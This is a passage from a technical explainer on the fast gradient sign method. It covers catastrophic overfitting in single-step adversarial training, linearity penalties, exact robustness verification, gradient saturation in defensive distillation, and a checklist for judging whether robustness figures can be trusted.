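where δ* is the change at which the linear estimate is worst. Finding δ* takes a few gradient steps. With two steps and only the first term, a CIFAR-10 network kept 44.50% accuracy under their strongest attack, whereas adversarial training with two steps gave zero. On ImageNet at 4/255, the full penalty with two steps gave 47.0%, compared with 39.7% for 30-step adversarial training, and training took 7 hours instead of 36. At 16/255 the penalty brought no benefit. Robust accuracy was about 6% with either method, and clean accuracy was 51.2% with the penalty and 64.1% without it.

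Weak attacks also came closer to matching strong ones on these networks. On CIFAR-10, moving from a weaker to a stronger attack lowered accuracy by 2.18 points for networks trained with the penalty and by 5.64 points for adversarially trained ones. Both attacks took many steps, so this comparison does not measure how well FGSM works. The networks also used softplus instead of ReLUs.

The method in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa*, called CURE, does apply to ReLU networks. Its penalty is

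‖∇ₓJ(x + hz) − ∇ₓJ(x)‖²

where z points along the sign of the gradient and has length 1, and h is a fixed distance. The paper compares gradients a finite distance apart because second derivatives miss the jumps in a ReLU network's gradient. The penalty therefore concerns the weak claim and allows the step to cross boundaries. Twenty epochs of fine-tuning raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under PGD-20 at 8/255 from 0.0% to 36.3%, without adversarial examples. The paper quotes 43.7% for adversarial training.

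The same paper compares FGSM with PGD directly, though on a network fine-tuned with adversarial examples instead of the penalty. At 4/255, the original network kept 38.0% accuracy under FGSM and 0.2% under PGD-20. After fine-tuning, the loss was much less curved, and the network kept 61.0% under FGSM and 56.9% under PGD-20, so the gap shrank from 38 points to 4.

Unlike GradAlign, both of these penalties improve robustness without adversarial examples, probably because they also penalise steepness. For example, if a two-class network's margin falls linearly from 5 to −5 over the attack step, FGSM is the best possible attack and GradAlign's penalty is zero. But the loss rises from 0.007 to 5.007, while its initial slope would give a rise of only 0.067, so γ is at least 4.9. The loss gradient also grows about 150-fold, which makes CURE's penalty large. A network can reduce either penalty by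 making the margin fall more slowly, which directly makes it more robust. The success of these two penalties is therefore weaker evidence about linearity than GradAlign's.

Rocamora and colleagues proposed a cheaper penalty, ELLE, in 2024. It takes two random points in the box, a and b, and a point c that lies a random fraction t of the way from a to b. The penalty is

[J(c) − (1 − t)J(a) − tJ(b)]²

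which is zero if the loss is linear between a and b. Since it uses only loss values, the weight update does not have to differentiate through a gradient. Pan and Yao (2026), in *FastAT Benchmark*, retrained about twenty fast methods under the same conditions, and ELLE took about half as long as GradAlign on CIFAR-10.

ELLE was also unreliable there. Its accuracy under AutoAttack averaged 32.46% over three runs, with a standard deviation of 25.27 points. Two runs near 47% and one near 3% would give about those figures. A possible weakness is that ELLE only tests random lines, along which the loss changes far less than along the attack. GradAlign also picks a random point, but it compares whole gradients, including the part that matters to the attacker. The strength of the penalty may matter too. *On Using Certified Training towards Empirical Robustness* (2024) tuned it separately for each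 dataset, and a variant called ELLE-A then prevented the collapse in every setting tested.

### Enlarging the linear regions themselves

Croce and colleagues aimed at the strong claim instead. Their penalty pushes region boundaries and class boundaries away from each training image:

max(0, 1 − d_B/t_B) + max(0, 1 − d_D/t_D)

Here d_B is the distance from the image to the edge of its linear region, and d_D is the distance from the image to where the prediction would change if the region's linear function applied everywhere. For a misclassified image, d_D is negative. The constants t_B and t_D are target distances, beyond which the penalty is zero.

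Large linear regions give provable guarantees. If d_B is 0.05 and d_D is 0.08, the network is linear up to a distance of 0.05, and its prediction cannot change within that distance. If d_B is 0.10 instead, the class boundary lies inside the region, so the nearest adversarial example is exactly 0.08 away, and a signed step toward the class with the nearest boundary reaches it. Croce and colleagues could compute this exact distance for up to 99% of test images, depending on the dataset. GradAlign offers no such guarantee, because gradients that agree at sampled points could still differ elsewhere in the box. Croce and colleagues also report that they could often prove nothing useful about networks trained with adversarial training alone.

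Enlarging the linear regions enough to contain an FGSM step is difficult in large networks. Croce and colleagues show clearly enlarged regions in an MNIST network with one hidden layer of 1,024 units. By Hanin and Rolnick's estimate, the nearest boundary in a network with 10,000 units is about 0.0001 away, while an FGSM step on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 has a Euclidean length of 1.7, so training would have to move a great many boundaries very far.

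Penalising only the nearest boundary makes slow progress, so Croce and colleagues penalise several at once. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (2019) describes the same problem and penalises a chosen percentage of the neurons closest to switching. GradAlign avoids the problem because it leaves the boundaries where they are and only penalises misalignment between the gradients on either side. Andriushchenko and Flammarion were able to use it on a ResNet-50.

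### Avoiding the collapse without a penalty

The main challenge to the linearity explanation is N-FGSM, introduced in *Make Some Noise* (de Jorge, Bibi and colleagues, 2022). N-FGSM draws random noise from a box that can be larger than the attack's, adds it to the training image, and takes a signed step from there without clipping the result back into the attack's box. It has no linearity penalty and takes about as long as plain FGSM training.

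These are Pan and Yao's results for accuracy under AutoAttack at 8/255. All the rows use averaged weights.

| Training | CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100 | Tiny-ImageNet | Time, CIFAR-10 | Time, Tiny-ImageNet |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| FGSM | 37.28% | 16.62% | 14.87% | 1,996 s | 8,109 s |
| N-FGSM | 47.77% | 24.86% | 18.79% | 1,941 s | 8,163 s |
| ELLE | 32.46% | 21.21% | 18.81% | 2,943 s | 19,270 s |
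| GradAlign | 47.99% | 25.37% | 17.87% | 5,612 s | 35,944 s |
| PGD | 50.49% | 26.90% | 19.77% | 7,027 s | 28,573 s |

N-FGSM matches GradAlign at about a third of the cost or less, and on Tiny-ImageNet GradAlign is slower than PGD training. (Plain FGSM does not score zero because Pan and Yao keep the weights that did best against PGD-10 on held-out images, which usually means weights from before the collapse.)

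N-FGSM also casts doubt on the idea that random starts help by shortening the perturbation. With noise of up to 2ε and a step of ε, the root-mean-square change per pixel is about 1.5ε, which is larger than in FGSM. However, the linear approximation only has to hold over the step from the noisy image, and that step is no longer than an FGSM step.

*Catastrophic Overfitting, Entropy Gap and Participation Ratio* (2025) replaces the signed step with one based on an ℓp norm, so that pixels with small derivatives move less than those with large ones. Networks trained this way reached 49.62% accuracy under AutoAttack on CIFAR-10, better than with GradAlign, and training took 1.42 times as much computation as FGSM training. With the signed step, the same recipe collapsed in one of three runs.

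These methods show that training does not need an explicit linearity penalty. It may still need linearity, since training on noisy images could itself keep the loss smooth. *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (Sivashankar, 2021) addresses this more directly with experiments on a simple network, where high local linearity seemed to be enough to prevent the collapse but was not necessary.

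Noise is also less dependable on other data. On PathMNIST, a dataset of medical images, N-FGSM ended with almost no robustness. Teymourian and colleagues list ELLE among the methods that stayed robust there but used much more time or memory.

### Cause or symptom?

Nonlinearity causes the attack itself to fail. FGSM can also fail on linear logits when there are three or more classes, but this does not explain a sudden collapse during training.

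Nonlinearity is best understood as an intermediate cause of the collapse. Pan observed, as did Teymourian and colleagues, that the gradient changes direction before accuracy under PGD falls, and GradAlign prevents the collapse by keeping that direction steady. But something in training must first make the loss nonlinear, so in that sense the nonlinearity is also a symptom. Sivashankar also found that the loss can become somewhat less linear without a collapse.

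A penalty can even cause the failure it is meant to prevent. When Pan's output penalty compared the attacked image with the attack's random starting point instead of the clean image, the network learned to flatten the loss in the direction that the attack uses. The result was gradient masking, and the network lost its robustness. The loss has to be well behaved around the image, which a penalty on the attack's path alone does not ensure.

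It is less clear what starts the process. In the four-filter network it was a noise-sensitive filter, but that does not explain why training favoured the filter. *Catastrophic overfitting can be induced with discriminative non-robust features* (2022) looks for the origin in the data, and reports that the collapse can be triggered by image features that help to identify the class but are easy for an attack to alter. On this account, a penalty on nonlinearity stops the network from coming to rely on those features but does not remove them from the data.

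## How far can a robustness figure from this attack be trusted?

Accuracy under FGSM is an upper bound on a network's true robust accuracy, which is the share of images it classifies correctly under every perturbation within the budget. Each successful attack finds a perturbation within the budget that causes an error, which one forward pass can confirm, so the image is correctly counted as not robust. A failed attack tests only one perturbation, and another may still cause an error, so the figure can overstate robustness.

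The box also contains the original image, so an image that the network misclassifies without an attack is not robust. FGSM sometimes corrects such a mistake, as in label leaking, and counting the corrected image as robust raises the figure further. An evaluation should count an image as robust only if the network classifies both the original and the attacked version correctly.

FGSM accuracy also can't rank networks by robustness, because it is only an upper bound on robust accuracy and may be too high by an unknown amount. If one network keeps 60% accuracy under FGSM and another keeps 50%, the second may still be more robust. After single-step adversarial training, a network can have high accuracy under FGSM and close to zero under PGD.

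### Comparing attacks with exact answers

Measuring the gap between this attack's robustness figure and the true figure requires knowing the true figure. *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake, 2017) computed it for several ReLU networks by writing the attacker's problem as a mixed-integer program, an optimisation problem with linear constraints in which some variables must be whole numbers.

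The box and the weight matrices are already linear, so only the ReLUs need special treatment. For a ReLU with input t and output y, the method first computes bounds l ≤ t ≤ u that hold everywhere in the box. If l is at least 0, the unit is always active and y = t. If u is at most 0, it is always inactive and y = 0. Otherwise, the method adds a switch a, which must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

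y ≥ 0, y ≥ t, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ t − l(1 − a)

When a = 0, the first and third constraints force y to be 0. When a = 1, the second and fourth force y to equal t. The solver then searches the box for an input at which a wrong class outscores the correct one. Given enough time, it either finds one or proves that none exists.

The earlier example of overshooting had the margin 0.5 − ReLU(x₁ + x₂) + 3·ReLU(x₁ − 0.3) at the input (0.1, 0.1). With ε = 0.1, the first ReLU's input stays between 0 and 0.4 and the second's between −0.3 and −0.1. Neither ReLU can switch, so the program needs no whole-number variables. With ε = 0.5, both can switch, which gives four combinations of on and off. The lowest margin is 0.5 in the two combinations with the first ReLU off and −0.4 in the two with it on. The solver therefore finds the adversarial example at (0.3, 0.6) that FGSM misses.

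With k undecided ReLUs, there are 2ᵏ on-off combinations, but a solver rarely has to try them all. It first lets each switch take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the problem easier. The solution to this easier problem bounds the true one, and the bound may already rule out every adversarial example. In one of Tjeng and colleagues' MNIST networks, an average of only 121 of the 4,804 ReLUs were undecided at ε = 0.1, and the solver settled more than 95% of the images without fixing any switches.

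For that network, Tjeng and colleagues found adversarial examples for 4.38% of test images and proved that the rest had none. This was the first exact result of this kind for an MNIST classifier at ε = 0.1. The table compares that network with three others of the same architecture, each trained for a larger ε. The last column gives the share of vulnerable images that PGD missed, counting only images that the network classifies correctly without an attack.

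| ε | Error without attack | Error under PGD | Exact error | Vulnerable images missed by PGD |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 11% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 18% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 21% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 43% |

At ε = 0.4, robust accuracy measured with PGD is 60.78%, but the true figure is 51.02%. Tjeng and colleagues did not test FGSM, but it usually finds fewer adversarial examples than PGD, so its figures would probably have been further off.

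PGD mostly missed images whose nearest adversarial example was close to the edge of the box. These images probably have fewer starting points from which the attack can reach an adversarial example. Tjeng and colleagues point out that a network could therefore look robust when it isn't, if training pushed many adversarial examples to a distance just below ε.

### What exact verifiers can handle

Exact verification has improved much since then, but it still works best on fairly small networks trained with verification in mind. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes six convolutional networks for CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet, all trained to be provably robust. The winning tool, α,β-CROWN, had up to 1,000 seconds for each of 60,000 test images and ran out of time on 2,994, or about 5%.

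The share of timeouts ranged from 1.3% to 14.3% across networks. One CIFAR-10 network had a proven robust accuracy of 66.04% at ε = 2/255, with 6.58% of images undecided, so its true robust accuracy is between 66.04% and 72.62%. This range is useful for most purposes, and no attack can establish its lower bound.

The competition also included two CIFAR-100 networks, the larger of which is almost identical to a standard ResNet-18. The organisers of that benchmark removed the easiest test cases, and the best tool settled 80% of the rest within the 100-second time limit. Transformers are harder, and the competition's vision transformers had only two or three layers. They classified about 60% of CIFAR-10 images correctly.

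Verification time depends as much on the training method as on the network's size. Tjeng and colleagues verified two MNIST networks of the same architecture at ε = 0.1. The one trained for provable robustness took 3.5 seconds per image on average, and the one trained with PGD took 136 seconds because about four and a half times as many of its ReLUs were undecided. Networks with ordinary adversarial training, for which people most often report attack results, are therefore among the harder ones to verify.

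Verifiers can also be wrong. In the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues recorded one incorrect or unsupported answer from α,β-CROWN, which solved 3,164 cases, and 94 from another leading tool. Rounding errors can also invalidate a proof, because the proofs usually assume exact arithmetic. In *Getting a-Round Guarantees*, Jin, Ohrimenko and Rubinstein (2022) exploited these errors to find adversarial examples within the certified Euclidean distance for up to 15% of images on an MNIST network. Some of these perturbations were shorter than the certified distance only in the thirteenth decimal place, so they undermine the guarantee much more than they change a robust accuracy figure.

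### Searching one linear region at a time

If a network is too large to verify, we can instead search its linear regions for adversarial examples that the attack missed. Every logit is affine within a region, so finding the smallest change there that alters the prediction is a convex problem that standard methods can solve. Solving it in every region would give the exact answer, but there are far too many regions.

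Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, search a sample of the network's linear regions. Their attack starts from an adversarial example found by a faster method. It picks random points nearby, solves the convex problem in the region containing each point, and continues from the best results. Because it uses the regions' boundaries directly, it does not depend on the gradient at the original image pointing towards an adversarial example.

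Croce and Hein compared attack results with exact solutions for 50 images on two tiny MNIST networks, measuring changes by Euclidean length. Their attack found the smallest possible change every time. DeepFool's changes were up to 1.6 times as long as necessary, and those from a strong attack by Carlini and Wagner were up to 1.45 times as long.

*Scaling up the randomized gradient-free adversarial attack reveals overestimation of robustness* (Croce, Rauber and Hein, 2019) extended the search to networks with more than 2.8 million units. Its most striking result came from an MNIST network adversarially trained with PGD inside the ℓ∞ box and tested against input changes of Euclidean length up to 2.0.

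| Attack | Robust accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| DeepFool | 91.8% |
| PGD, one start | 81.2% |
| Carlini and Wagner's attack, 100,000 iterations | 64.4% |
| PGD, 10,000 starts | 53.6% |
| Linear-region search | 3.2% |

The network appeared at least moderately robust under four established attacks, but it was not. Even thousands of restarts can leave a robustness figure wrong by 50 points when every restart relies on the same kind of gradient. The result concerns a kind of change that the network had not been trained to withstand, so it doesn't rule out robustness inside the box.

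On CIFAR-10, the search did about as well as the best of the other attacks, so misleading gradients were not a large problem there. The search was slow, however. It took 150 hours for 500 images on one CIFAR-10 network, while PGD with 10,000 starts took about 18 hours at a single budget.

### When the softmax rounds the gradient to zero

FGSM can also fail because of limited numerical precision. Suppose a two-class network gives the correct class a logit 120 higher than the other class's. The other class's probability is then about e⁻¹²⁰, or 8 × 10⁻⁵³. Single-precision arithmetic, which most networks use, cannot represent a positive number below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so the computer stores zero. The gradient of the loss is the margin's gradient multiplied by minus this probability, so every entry becomes zero. The sign of zero is zero, so FGSM returns the image unchanged, and an evaluation counts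 the image as robust without having tested any perturbation.

Dividing both logits by 10 before the softmax fixes this. The lead falls to 12, and the rival's probability rises to about 6 × 10⁻⁶, which the computer can store. Predictions stay the same because the division doesn't change which logit is larger. The gradient is still tiny, but FGSM uses only the sign of each entry, which is lost only when the entry is exactly zero.

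Smaller leads can cause a less obvious error. The loss gradient has one term that lowers the correct class's logit and another that raises the rival's. When the lead exceeds about 17, the correct class's probability rounds to exactly 1, and the usual way of computing the gradient makes the first term zero. The second term stays non-zero until the lead reaches about 104. Between these two leads, FGSM still moves every pixel but accounts only for the rival's logit, so some signs can be wrong. A division that only makes the gradient non-zero may therefore not be enough.

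With more than two classes, dividing the logits also changes how much each rival class contributes to the gradient, so the attack may push the input toward several rivals at once. Using the margin as the loss avoids both problems because the margin is computed without the softmax.

### Defensive distillation

The best-known case of this failure is defensive distillation, which Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) introduced in *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks*. The method trains a first network with its logits divided by a constant temperature T. It then trains a second network with the same architecture, also at temperature T, to reproduce the first network's probabilities. After training, the second network runs at T = 1.

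Papernot and colleagues reported that defensive distillation cut the success rate of an attack that alters selected pixels from 95% to less than 0.5% on one network. *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* (Papernot and McDaniel, 2016) then tested the method against FGSM, and the result looked like nearly perfect robustness. With ε = 0.3 on MNIST, the attack succeeded on 88.03% of images for an ordinary network and on fewer than 1.5% for a network distilled at T = 100.

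Carlini and Wagner (2016), in *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks*, showed that the apparent robustness of defensive distillation was mostly an effect of scale. A network trained with its logits divided by 100 learns to make them about 100 times larger, and they stay large when the division is removed after training. The sum of their absolute values averaged 482 on a distilled network and 5.8 on an ordinary one. The large logits saturated the softmax, so the loss gradient was almost always exactly zero.

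The distilled network still had adversarial examples, and Carlini and Wagner's attack found one for every image they tried. Their attack takes many steps and works on differences between logits, so saturation does not affect it. For the easiest wrong class on MNIST, the largest change to any pixel averaged 0.14 on the distilled network and 0.13 on the ordinary one. Both are less than half the budget at which FGSM had almost always failed.

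In a shorter paper, *Defensive Distillation is Not Robust to Adversarial Examples* (2016), the same two researchers repaired the pixel-selecting attack by dividing the logits by T and making two other small changes. The repaired attack reached a chosen wrong class for 96.4% of images while altering 4.7% of the pixels on average. *Extending Defensive Distillation* (2017) accepts that attackers can evade the original defence and proposes a revised version.

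Carlini and Wagner report that dividing the logits by T did not make FGSM work on distilled networks, and they could not explain why. The same kind of rescaling did work on Brendel and Bethge's saturated ReLU network. Perhaps the zero gradients on distilled networks hid a second problem, such as a loss that curves along the step or several rival classes whose gradients point in different directions. Although FGSM still failed on the distilled networks after the rescaling, they were about as vulnerable as ordinary ones.

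### A checking procedure

Carlini and Wagner advise finding out why an attack failed. As Tjeng and colleagues note, Athalye, Carlini and Wagner defeated several defences other than distillation in 2018 by working around gradients that had become uninformative. The following tests look for such problems, starting with the one that takes the least work.

1. Count the zeros in the gradient. If many images have a gradient that is entirely zero, the attack has not tested them. Rescale the logits or use higher precision, then run it again.

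2. Sweep ε. Accuracy under a perfect attack can never rise with ε, so if accuracy under FGSM rises, the attack is missing adversarial examples that it found with shorter steps. The far end of the sweep is informative too. With pixel values from 0 to 1 and ε = 0.5, an attacker can turn every image into the same uniform grey, so true robust accuracy on ten equally common classes cannot exceed 10%.

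3. Compare one step with many. Repeated attacks can correct a first step that overshoots. When Carlini and Wagner aimed at randomly chosen wrong classes and allowed any ε, FGSM reached the target for 42% of MNIST images and 2% of ImageNet images. The repeated form succeeded on 100% and 99%. The steps must be long enough in total to reach any part of the box, or the comparison can hide the problem.

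4. Add random starts. The gradient at the original image may be misleading even when gradients nearby are useful, as in networks after single-step training. Several starts also reduce the risk that a repeated attack stops at a poor local maximum. If accuracy keeps falling as the number of starts grows, the figure has not settled.

5. Try a margin-based loss, aimed at each wrong class in turn. This avoids saturation and stops rivals from interfering with one another. Carlini and Wagner compared seven loss functions on MNIST, again with random target classes. An attack on the difference between two probabilities succeeded on 44% to 74% of images, depending on how it kept pixel values in range. The same attack on the difference between logits always succeeded.

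6. Compare the margin's gradient at the two ends of the step. A cosine close to 1 suggests that the direction remained useful, and one close to 0 means that FGSM's figure deserves little trust. A high cosine is not proof of robustness, because it gives no information about other parts of the box.

7. Try attacks that do not use the network's own gradient. Adversarial examples computed on another network are cheap to test, and Carlini and Wagner found that examples which fool an ordinary network with high confidence also fool a distilled one. Random search and estimates from loss values need only the network's outputs. If any of these attacks beats one that uses the gradient, the gradient is hiding adversarial examples.

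An image should count as robust only if every attack failed on it. Averaging over attacks, or reporting each one separately, overstates robustness because different attacks often succeed on different images.

The standard test, AutoAttack, combines several of these checks. It runs two versions of PGD that adjust their own step sizes, an attack that searches for the nearest decision boundary, and a random search that uses no gradients. One of the PGD versions uses a margin-based loss that is unchanged when all the logits are scaled by a constant, so large logits alone cannot make it fail. AutoAttack's result is still an upper bound, and MALT finds a few adversarial examples that it misses. Defences that make gradients useless in a new way may also need an attack designed for them, as the k-winners-take-all networks did.

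### Where FGSM is still a sensible choice

FGSM is a good way to show that a network is vulnerable. If accuracy under the attack falls close to zero, as it often does on networks with standard training, this upper bound on robust accuracy is already close to the true value, and a stronger, slower attack can lower it only slightly.

The fast gradient sign method is also the right attack where it finds the worst perturbation exactly, as on two-class linear models. For a two-class ReLU network, bounds on the ReLUs' inputs can show that no ReLU switches on or off anywhere in the box of allowed perturbations. The network is then linear within the box, so if this attack fails, no perturbation in the box can succeed. Computing the bounds can take little computation.

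Using FGSM instead of PGD in adversarial training can save most of the computation, provided that someone regularly measures accuracy under a multi-step attack on held-out images. Accuracy under FGSM should not be used to decide when to stop training or which weights to keep.
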